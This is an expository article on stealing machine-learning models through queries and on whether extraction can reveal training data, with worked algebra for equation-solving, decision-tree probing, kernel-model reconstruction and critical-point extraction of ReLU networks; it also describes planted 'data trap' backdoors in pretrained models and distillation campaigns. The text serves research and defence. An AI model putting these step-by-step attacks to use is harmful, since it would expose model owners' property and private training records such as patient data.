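# Model extraction by queries, and whether query access to a finetuned model can reveal its training inputs

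## What an attacker can ask of a model, and what might leak

Model extraction, which many authors call model stealing, means recovering a machine-learning model's parameters, or a close copy of its behaviour, from its answers to chosen queries. Attackers have this opportunity because many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell predictions, so customers can send inputs and receive answers but cannot see the parameters. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces the subject back to 2005, but most of the literature came after *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models they had trained in their own accounts on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML.

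Owners keep a model's parameters secret partly because training is expensive and partly because a model can reveal information about its training data. For example, a hospital may let outsiders query a diagnostic model but must still keep the patient records used to train it confidential. Whether queries can reveal those records depends on how the model computes its answers and how training encodes the data in its parameters.

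### From an input to an answer

A model is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns other numbers. Its parameters are the constants inside the function, which training sets. In the plainest kind of neural network the computation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds one more constant, its bias. A ReLU unit (for "rectified linear unit") then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$, the unit turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ into

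$$h = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b).$$

The next layer does the same with the outputs of the previous one. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write 784-128-1 for a network with 784 inputs, 128 ReLU units and a single output. Even this small network has about 100,000 parameters. Its function is piecewise linear, and the slope changes only where a unit switches between zero and a positive value.

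A classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into confidence scores by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the scores are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted label is "cat". Both steps lose information, since adding 5 to all three logits would leave the scores unchanged, and many different sets of scores give the same label.

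### How training puts data into the parameters

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. One step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

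$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot (\text{average gradient over the batch}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Much of the later work relies on how a training step changes a single ReLU unit in the first layer. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) writes out the gradient. Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. If the output is positive on the input $\mathbf{x}$, the gradient is $g\,\mathbf{x}$ for the unit's weights and $g$ for its bias. If the output is zero, both gradients are zero and the example leaves no trace in the unit. So when the output is positive, a training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights. For example, if the input is (1, 2), $g = 3$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights change by (−0.3, −0.6) and the bias by −0.3. Anyone who saw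 the parameters before and after that step could divide the weight change by the bias change and recover (1, 2) exactly.

Ordinary training is much more complicated than this. Each step averages over a batch, and the final parameters contain only the total of thousands of steps, so simple division can't recover a single example from them.

Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, often private, dataset. A developer downloads a general-purpose model, typically adds a new final layer for the classes of interest, and trains the model in the usual way, running gradient steps over the private data several times. The practice is very common. Feng and Tramèr put the number of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, at nearly 500,000 in 2024. A fully finetuned model consists of the pretrained parameters, as changed by training on the private data, and the new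 layer.

### What comes back from a query

White-box access means being able to read the model's parameters, which is how work on extraction generally uses the term. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it more broadly in its taxonomy, where a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. That definition doesn't suit attacks that try to extract training data, because the attacker would already have it.

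Black-box access, or query access, means being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. How much an attacker can learn this way depends heavily on what the outputs include. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores along with the predicted class. In the hard-label setting, the model returns only the class, so an attacker learns which side of a decision boundary an input falls on and has to locate the boundary by changing the input and querying again.

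A language model is in effect a classifier over tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, and a program runs it repeatedly to produce text. It therefore has logits too, one per token, but customers may not be able to see them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) treats an interface that returns every logit as a strawman. It describes the commercial interfaces of the time as returning the logarithms of the top few probabilities and letting the customer raise or lower chosen logits. Some newer interfaces return less. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that requests for log-probabilities produce on GPT-5 series models, which says that the feature is unavailable for reasoning models. The customer then gets only text, usually drawn at random using scores that the interface doesn't show.

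How much control the attacker has over the input also matters. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the attacker's numbers go straight into the model, from indirect ones, where the service first processes a photograph or document in a way the attacker may not know. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit arbitrary real-valued inputs, see unprocessed outputs from 64-bit arithmetic, and who knows the network's architecture (its number of layers and their sizes). A web form that accepts a photograph and returns "benign" is also black-box access, but a result for one of these settings does not apply to the other without further argument.

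### What can leak

The leaks that make the news copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes the same practice across several American models. In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new countermeasures seem to have cut this collection by 90 to 99%. In these cases, the developer's model gets better at coding or using tools, but the developer does not obtain Claude's parameters or, usually, its training examples.

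Recovering the parameters themselves is a separate task, which researchers have so far managed mostly in the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues recovered the parameters of the 784-128-1 network above, trained to read handwritten digits, in under an hour with about three million queries.

Other attacks go after the training data. Membership inference is the modest one: the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to spot the difference between a target's predictions on inputs from its training set and its predictions on other inputs. They tried this on, among other things, models built from hospital discharge records. One bit of information can do harm there. If every patient in a study has the same rare disease, then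 membership is a diagnosis. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what an observer sees, addresses exactly this kind of inference.)

Model inversion produces a typical input for a class. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) took a face-recognition model and a person's name, and searched for the image that maximized the model's confidence score for that name. The result was blurry, but the better crowd workers, shown a line-up, picked out the right person close to 95% of the time for the simplest of the three models attacked. The search returns the input the model scores as most typical of the class, rather than an actual training image. Here it resembles a real photograph because every image in the class shows the same person. An image recovered for the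 class "dog" need not look like any dog in the training set. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) points out that "model inversion" also refers to a second attack, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and infers the missing sensitive entry, such as a genetic marker.

Reconstruction recovers an actual training input. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) did this for two-class classifiers, using the model's parameters and a theory of which solution gradient training tends to reach. This is the most serious leak for the owner of a finetuned model, because the attacker can obtain a real training record without already having a candidate.

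Researchers use the term "model extraction" loosely. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) classifies the extraction of training data, and even attacks on prompts, as model extraction. A headline about "extraction" from a language model may therefore refer to copying its abilities or recovering its training text, which need different protections.

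### How close a copy has to be

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) supplies the usual terms for how closely a copy matches the original model. A copy has high accuracy if it gets the right answers about as often as the original, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers, including the mistakes. If the original misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, a high-accuracy copy should still read it as a 7, while a high-fidelity copy reads it as a 1. Someone distilling a model has little use for its mistakes, but someone planning a membership test wants a copy that reproduces the original's confidence as closely as possible.

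Functional equivalence is stricter still, and asks for agreement on all inputs, including static that no camera would ever produce. Carlini and colleagues allow for small errors. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In words, the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. The extracted copy of the digit network differed from the original by at most $2^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, on all inputs.

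An attacker cannot recover a model's exact parameters from queries, because different parameters can define the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer along with their weights. This ambiguity does little to hinder a search for training data in the weights, because rescaling multiplies all of a unit's incoming weights by the same number, so if they form an image, it remains recognizable.

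Extracting a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on almost every input, so an attacker has to happen upon the tiny region where the output is nonzero. With 8-bit pixels, extracting such a network only 30 units wide can take on the order of $10^{24}$ queries. These networks are worst cases, built to be difficult, and successful attacks rely on the target being better behaved. The paper's NP-hardness theorem is about checking whether two networks are equivalent given the weights of both, though NIST cites the paper as showing that functionally equivalent extraction is NP-hard.

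### Three parties, and two gaps to cross

A supplier publishes a pretrained model, a developer finetunes it on private data and puts the result online, and a user sends it queries. If the supplier is honest, the only possible attacker is the user. The user may still know the parameters from which the developer started, since anyone can download a public pretrained model.

Feng and Tramèr consider an attacker who supplies the pretrained model. The attacker alters its parameters once, before the developer downloads them, and does not observe the finetuning. Afterwards the attacker has either white-box access to the finetuned model or the query access of an ordinary customer. The alteration plants units that each store one training input in their weights and then stay inactive, which Feng and Tramèr call data traps. The attack only requires the developer to trust the download and finetune as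 usual.

An outsider who wants to recover a training input through a model's parameters must first work out the parameters from the model's answers, then reconstruct the input from the parameters. Haim and colleagues suggest chaining these two kinds of attack, but each has its own requirements. Extraction may require precise scores and a small network, and reconstruction works only if training has left the data in the parameters in a readable form. Some older kinds of model contain training points outright, as Tramèr and colleagues observed of kernel logistic regression, so copying one reveals those points directly. An ordinary neural network holds only the combined effect of its gradient steps, with the contributions of individual examples mixed together, unless someone has arranged for it to hold more. When does recovering the parameters also recover the data, and can queries alone do it?

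## Solving for a model's parameters from its confidence scores

For the simplest models, recovering the parameters takes only school algebra. Tramèr and colleagues built their 2016 attacks on this fact, and the field still uses their terms. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), for example, lists "equation-solving attacks" among the standard kinds of extraction. The 2016 paper won a Test of Time Award in August 2026 (University of Toronto, *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, 2026). It also describes two ways to recover training data from a model's parameters, both of which work only under rather special conditions.

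### One equation per answer

Logistic regression is a classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in the input by a weight, sums the products, adds a bias $\beta$ and passes the total through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta).$$

The result $p$ is the confidence score for one class, and the other class gets $1-p$. An attacker has to solve for $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and one bias.

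The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different totals, so the attacker can undo it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta.$$

The attacker chose $\mathbf{x}$ and received $p$. The left side is therefore a known number, and the right side is linear in the unknowns.

For example, an attacker can recover a model with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 in three queries. The query (0, 0) returns 0.6225, and $\ln(0.6225/0.3775)$ is 0.5. Both inputs are zero, so this number is the bias. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, which converts to 2.5. That is the first weight plus the bias, so the first weight is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, which converts to −0.5, so the second weight is −1.

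In general, $d+1$ queries are necessary, and they suffice if none of the equations follows from the others. The queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have failed here because they lie on a line, which makes the third equation twice the second minus the first. Randomly chosen queries almost never have this problem. The attacker can pick all the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so a model with ten inputs takes eleven queries whether its owner trained it on a hundred records or a hundred million.

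Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on six two-class data sets, including census incomes and breast cancer records, and extracted each model with $d+1$ queries. They compared each copy with the original on held-out data and on inputs sampled uniformly at random from the input space, which would reveal a copy that was right only on realistic inputs. The labels always matched, and the scores differed by less than $10^{-9}$. The attacks took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Even the largest would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries.

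### More classes and a hidden layer

Softmax regression extends this to $c$ classes. Each class $i$ has its own weights and bias, which give a logit $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores. The model has $c(d+1)$ parameters, and each query returns $c$ scores.

Tramèr and colleagues treat the resulting equations as a nonlinear system with no analytic solution and solve it numerically. They start from a guess, compare the scores it implies with the scores the service returned, and adjust the guess to shrink the difference. This is ordinary training, except that the target's scores take the place of correct labels. For softmax regression with a small penalty on large weights, the function they minimize has only one minimum.

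Softmax scores actually allow an algebraic shortcut as well. Dividing one score by another cancels their common denominator, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{x} + (\beta_i-\beta_j).$$

This is linear again, so $d+1$ sufficiently precise answers determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the scores depend only on those differences. This method doesn't work for the "one-vs-rest" variant, which trains a separate logistic regression for each class and rescales the results to add up to one.

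The same numerical search works on a small neural network. Tramèr and colleagues used census data with 105 inputs and five classes, and put a layer of 20 hidden units before the softmax. The first layer has 105 × 20 weights and 20 biases, and the second has 20 × 5 weights and 5 biases, for a total of 2,225 unknowns.

| Target | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
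|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Each query to the network returns five scores that must add up to one, so it gives four independent equations. The 1,112 queries in the network's first row therefore give 4,448 equations, twice the number of unknowns, but the copy still disagrees with the original on about one random input in eighteen. With a hidden layer, the solver can settle in a local minimum, a set of parameters that no small change improves but that isn't the best one. Extra queries helped a lot, and solving never took more than about three minutes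 on a laptop.

The result is a close copy of the network's behaviour, and Tramèr and colleagues don't claim to have found its actual weights. Jagielski and colleagues found that randomness in training, even just from the graphics processor, prevents two runs from producing identical models, so a copy of a large model made by training can't match its target perfectly. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, concludes that the original equation-solving attack suits simple models with few parameters and is ineffective for deep networks.

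The attacker also has to know, or guess, what type of model is behind the interface. When Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units to the 530-parameter softmax model, they got a worse copy despite using ten times as many queries. It agreed with the original on 99.5% of labels, and its score errors were about $10^{-2}$ instead of under $10^{-7}$. An attacker who isn't sure of the type can fit several to the same set of answers and keep whichever fits best.

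### Finding the paths of a decision tree

Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a number is above 40, and each result determines the next test. The last test leads to a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score computed from the training examples that reached it. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so an attacker can't use the score to write an equation for the thresholds in those tests.

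The attack uses the confidence score to identify which leaf of the decision tree an input reached. If two inputs both come back as "approve" with confidence 0.87341, they probably reached the same leaf. The attacker can then change one feature of an input at a time and see when the score changes.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that takes a size between 0 and 100 and a colour. The attacker starts with size 50 and colour red, and notes the tag. Setting the size to 0 and then to 100 produces two other tags, so the tree must test size. The attacker finds the changes at 40 and 60 by repeatedly halving the interval, so the first leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. Finding one threshold to within a thousandth takes about 17 queries. The attacker then tries each colour, records which ones lead to the same leaf, and repeats the procedure from every new leaf.

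For a tree with $m$ leaves, $d_{\text{cat}}$ categorical inputs with $k$ possible values each, and $d_{\text{cont}}$ numerical inputs with range $b$ and search precision $\epsilon$, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

$$m\left(d_{\text{cat}}\,k + d_{\text{cont}}\,m\log_2\frac{b}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The method becomes unreliable when several leaves share a tag. If changing the size moves the input to another leaf with the same label and score, the attacker sees no change and misses the tree's test on size. One public tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, and the copy agreed with it on 92% of test data.

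An attacker could get around this because BigML, as a convenience, accepted queries with some inputs left blank and stopped at the first test it couldn't apply. The attacker could send an empty query to get the tag of the tree's first test, fill in one input at a time to find out which input that test used, and then work down the tree layer by layer. This method recovered the steak tree perfectly with 4,013 queries. For a 318-leaf tree that predicted a taxpayer's state, it reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

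More recent attacks on trees use other kinds of extra output. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses counterfactual explanations, which give a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. Each explanation exposes a decision boundary, so the attack splits the input space at that boundary and repeats the process in each part. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Otto and colleagues have bounded the number of counterfactual queries needed to recover a linear classifier. *TrEEStealer* (2026), which steals trees through hardware side channels, argues that attacks relying on explanations are practical only if the platform provides them, which it may not do.

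### The tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attacks against their own models hosted on Amazon and BigML, and told the companies about the results in February 2016.

The researchers trained a decision tree with 26 leaves on BigML to judge credit risk, offered it for paid predictions, and queried it from a second account. They recovered its exact paths with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes, mostly spent waiting for the service to respond. The attack took 1,722 queries when they left no inputs blank.

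"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" used Amazon's machine learning service to train a model that recognizes handwritten digits from 64 pixel values. The model had ten classes with 65 parameters each, or 650 unknowns, and 650 queries produced a copy that matched the original on every input tested. The extraction took 70 seconds and cost $0.07.

For that test, Tramèr and colleagues had switched off one of Amazon's default settings, which sorted each numerical input into a bin and gave the model only the bin. With the setting on, the attacker's numbers didn't enter the equations directly. To find the edges of the bins, they varied one input until the output changed. Once they had all the edges, they could bin the inputs themselves and solve the equations as before. For a census model with the default settings, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

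The bin edges also leak a little information about the training data. Amazon placed them so that each bin held an equal share of the training examples. If the input is a patient's age and there are ten bins, the edges show the age below which a tenth of the patients fall, then two tenths, and so on. These statistics describe the whole group and don't expose any single record.

AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning* now states that the service no longer accepts new users, so nobody can repeat the experiment in its original form. The algebra still works on any interface that returns precise scores from a model of this type.

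### When the model returns only labels

Extraction is more expensive in the hard-label setting, but for simple models it remains feasible.

Lowd and Meek had published a method for linear classifiers with two classes in 2005. The attacker finds one input on each side of the decision boundary and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them, keeping the half that contains the boundary. After ten halvings, the remaining segment is about a thousandth of its original length. In the example above, the model assigns (0, 0) and (0, 1) to different classes, and the search between them ends near (0, 0.5). A search between (0, 1) and (1, 1) ends near (0.25, 1). The boundary is the straight line through these two points, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$.

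The attacker now knows the boundary but can't tell how steeply the confidence rises on either side of it. Weights of (20, −10) with a bias of 5 would produce the same labels as weights of (2, −1) with a bias of 0.5, but much more extreme confidence scores. A copy made from labels alone can therefore match the original's label on every input and still give different confidence scores.

Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this attack, 50 times as many as for solving the equations. They also tried a more general method, adaptive retraining. The attacker queries some random inputs and trains a copy on the labels, then queries new inputs that the copy is least certain about and trains again. With 827 queries on average, the copies of linear models agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*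 describes later work that developed the connection between this method and active learning, the study of how to choose which examples to label.

Extracting softmax models without scores took about 26,000 queries on average for 99.9% agreement, roughly 100 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, choosing the inputs cleverly gave little benefit over choosing them at random, and 108,200 queries on average gave 99.16% agreement on test data. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that larger query budgets would save an attacker money over paying for predictions, although cryptanalysts have since recovered the parameters of deeper networks from labels alone.

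### Inverting an extracted copy

Many attacks on training data require white-box access. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction attacks, suggests that an attacker who can only query a model could steal it first, then run these attacks on the copy. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried this with the face-recognition attack of Fredrikson and colleagues, which searches for the image that maximizes the model's confidence in a given name.

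The search requires knowing how the confidence changes with each pixel. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate this quickly, but one who doesn't has to change the pixels one at a time and query the model again after each change. The images had 10,304 pixels, and Fredrikson and colleagues said each estimate would take about two queries per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues counted 20,600 queries for one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the model.

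They sent 41,216 queries instead, fitted a copy of the softmax model to the answers, and ran the search on the copy. The faces looked the same as those from the original model, and the attack used about one-twentieth as many queries. It took about 11 hours, nearly all spent fitting the copy, compared with 16 hours for the original attack.

These figures are rough. The paper gives 41,216 as both the number of queries and the number of equations, which can't be right because each answer contains 40 scores. The factor of 20 and the timings only make sense if it is the number of queries. The direct attack needs 20,600 queries for a single estimate of how the confidence changes, and Fredrikson and colleagues' search took between five and six steps on average, so the attack may need several times more queries than the comparison assumes. By the paper's own figures, extraction needs fewer queries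 than the direct attack only from about the second face onward.

Inversion takes less work if the attacker copies the model first, but it still produces only a typical image of the class. Shokri and colleagues ran inversion on a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks, and people couldn't recognize anything in the resulting pictures.

Later inversion attacks use image generators to produce much more realistic faces, and researchers have reported success rates above 90%. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of these successes aren't real. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private data, assigns the reconstructed image to the right person. Ho and colleagues gave such a classifier reconstructed images that did not look like the target person. In one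 set-up it accepted 89% of them as the target, compared with under 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers. The attacks had found images that fool classifiers of this type, so a realistic face from an inversion attack is weak evidence that anyone's photograph has leaked.

### Models that contain their training points

Kernel logistic regression leaks data much more directly, because training examples are among its parameters. It replaces each class's weighted sum with

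$$z_i(\mathbf{x}) = \beta_i + \alpha_{i,1}K(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_1) + \dots + \alpha_{i,s}K(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_s).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_s$ are training examples, which Tramèr and colleagues call representers, and the $\alpha$s are learned weights, one for each pair of class and representer. The model classifies a new input by comparing it with the representers, using the kernel $K$ to measure how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the radial basis function, $K(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = e^{-\gamma\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert^2}$, which is 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart.

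For example, suppose a model stores one number, a patient's test result $a$, and computes $z(x) = \alpha e^{-(x-a)^2}$. The attacker knows neither $a$ nor $\alpha$. The attacker queries the model at 0 and 1, converts the scores to values of $z$ as before, and divides the second value by the first. The unknown $\alpha$ cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $2a-1$. If the two values are 1.055 and 1.922, the logarithm is 0.6, so the patient's result was 0.8.

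With many stored examples there is no such formula, and the attacker has to search numerically. Tramèr and colleagues built a digit classifier with 20 stored images of 64 pixels each. This gave 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and 10 biases. They made 5,000 queries, each returning ten scores, which gave them 50,000 equations to solve. They started the search from random noise. Their paper shows five of the stored digits next to the closest recovered images, which clearly resemble them.

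In that test, the attackers knew how many examples the model stored. They then attacked a second model, which stored all 1,257 of its training images, by fitting a copy that stored only ten. The recovered images looked like the average of each class, so the attack no longer revealed individual examples.

Shokri and colleagues weren't convinced even by the first result. The evidence was a few selected pairs of similar-looking pictures, but handwritten digits of the same class all look alike, so a recovered 3 will resemble the 3s in the training set whether or not it is one of them.

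Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*. They trained kernel models on 500 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, then attacked the models with queries alone. They knew the type of kernel and received the models' raw outputs. They started with 500 random candidate images and adjusted the images and their weights until the resulting model gave the same outputs as the target.

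A photograph counted as recovered if it and one of the candidates were each other's closest match. With their best kernel, they recovered 81% of the photographs, and 77% also passed a stricter test of visual similarity. With 700 candidates, more than the number of photographs, the figure rose to 97%. Photographs of different objects vary far more than handwritten digits do, so this largely answers Shokri and colleagues' objection.

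Barzilai and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of kernels, enough queries determine the training points. If an attacker makes more than $n(d+2)$ random queries, where $d is the number of values in each point and $n$ is at least the number of training points, then with probability one, any set of $n$ candidates that reproduces all the answers exactly includes every training point. For 500 photographs with 3,072 values each, this comes to about 1.5 million queries, although fewer seem to be enough in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search will find such a set.

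Other models that store training examples have the same weakness. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) had already warned that publishing a kernel classifier reveals its training data. Kernel classifiers include kernel support vector machines, which were more popular than kernel logistic regression. In 2016, none of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined offered kernel logistic regression.

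A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, can reveal its training examples even though it doesn't store them. Software libraries commonly record how many training examples of each class passed through each point of each tree. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, used a constraint solver to look for a data set that fits all these counts. They recovered the training data almost perfectly when every tree was trained on all the examples, and most of it when each tree was trained on a random sample. They needed to read the forest directly, but someone with only query access would first have to extract the trees and the counts. Tramèr and colleagues, who didn't test forests, suspected that combining many trees would make extraction harder.

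### Why ordinary networks are different

Shokri and colleagues pointed out that the kernel attack doesn't extend to models that don't store training examples. The census network, for example, has only 2,225 parameters, too few to store its training set of some 30,000 records with 105 entries each, or over three million numbers. But many modern networks have more parameters than their training data has numbers, so size alone doesn't rule out that they store training examples.

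The more general reason has to do with addition. Suppose that the kernel is just the product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_r$. The sum over stored examples then becomes

$$\sum_r \alpha_r\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_r) = \Big(\sum_r \alpha_r\mathbf{x}_r\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x},$$

which is ordinary logistic regression. The examples now affect the model only through their weighted total $\mathbf{w}$. If the total is (4, 2), the examples might have been (1, 2) and (3, 0), or (4, 0) and (0, 2), or any number of other combinations. All of them define the same model, so no query can tell them apart. With the radial basis function, by contrast, each example produces its own bump in the output, and different sets of examples give different functions.

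As in the linear case, the final weights of each unit in a neural network's first layer are its starting weights plus the sum of all the training steps. The ReLU or sigmoid is applied after the unit multiplies the input by those weights, so it cannot separate the contributions of individual training examples. Even perfect extraction of the weights therefore recovers only the total of those contributions.

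A network does have many units, each with a different sum, and together they may contain enough information to recover the training inputs, as Haim and colleagues did for some two-class networks. Barzilai and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult in general. One of the kernels they attacked, the neural tangent kernel, approximates the behaviour of very wide networks. From it they recovered 23% of the photographs, and fewer than 5% passed the stricter similarity test.

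A single unit's weights directly reveal a training input only if exactly one example changed the unit and nothing changed it afterwards. Ordinary training almost never produces such a unit.

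## Recovering a ReLU network from the points where its slope changes

Tramèr and colleagues' fitted network copied its target's behaviour but didn't show what any single unit had learned. To find out whether a unit's weights hold a training input, an attacker needs those weights. The 2020 method of Carlini and colleagues recovers them one unit at a time, up to a scale factor for each unit. It involves no training and needs no data resembling the training set.

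The method relies on critical points, the inputs at which a ReLU network's slope changes because some unit's weighted sum is zero, the point where the unit switches on or off. Each critical point lets the attacker examine one unit.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of the steps:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 8).$$

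A and B are the first and second hidden units. The attacker knows the network's shape and can query the network, but doesn't know any of the numbers.

### Finding critical points

The attacker chooses a straight line through the input space and queries the model at points along it. A plot of the output against position on the line is a chain of straight segments, and each corner is a critical point. The attacker measures the slope at any position by querying two points close together on the line and dividing the difference in output by the distance between them.

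If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a corner in between. To find it, the attacker can extend the straight segments from both ends and calculate where they cross. If the interval contains only one corner, it must be at the crossing. The attacker checks this by querying that point and comparing the output with the predicted value. This is quicker than halving the interval repeatedly, which needs another query for every extra binary digit of precision.

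For example, suppose the attacker holds $x_2$ at 2 and varies $x_1$ from 0 to 6. The output is 0 with slope 0 at the left end, and 32 with slope 7 at the right end. The lines through these endpoints with these slopes cross at $x_1 \approx 1.43$, where both have the value 0, but the network returns about 2.57. The interval must therefore contain more than one corner, so the attacker splits it at $x_1 = 3$, where the output is 12 and the slope is 6. The lines now cross at $x_1 = 1$ in the left half and $x_1 = 4$ in the right half. The network returns 0 and 18 at these points, which matches the lines, so the attacker has found two critical points, (1, 2) and (4, 2).

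Several corners could in principle line up so that the prediction is correct by chance. Carlini and colleagues consider this a pathological case that doesn't occur in practice.

In a larger network, the attacker searches along many random lines to find every unit, but misses any unit that never switches between on and off along those lines. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) reports that some units in trained networks were always off. Leaving such a unit out doesn't change the copy's behaviour, but any information in its weights stays hidden.

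### From slope changes to weights

At (1, 2), unit A is exactly at zero. If the attacker takes small enough steps away from this point, no other unit switches. The other units then contribute the same slope on both sides, so subtracting one slope from the other leaves only A's contribution.

For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a small step $\epsilon$, the change in slope is

$$\frac{f(\mathbf{x}+\epsilon\mathbf{v}) + f(\mathbf{x}-\epsilon\mathbf{v}) - 2f(\mathbf{x})}{\epsilon} = c\,|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}|,$$

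where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the unit's weights and $c$ measures how strongly the unit affects the output. The absolute value appears because one of the two steps always switches the unit on, whichever direction that is. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $f(1,2) = 0$, the attacker gets the following results.

| Direction | Output one step forward | Output one step back | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | $f(1.1,\,2) = 0.6$ | $f(0.9,\,2) = 0$ | 6 |
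| $x_2$ only | $f(1,\,2.1) = 0$ | $f(1,\,1.9) = 0.2$ | 2 |
| Both together | $f(1.1,\,2.1) = 0.4$ | $f(0.9,\,1.9) = 0$ | 4 |

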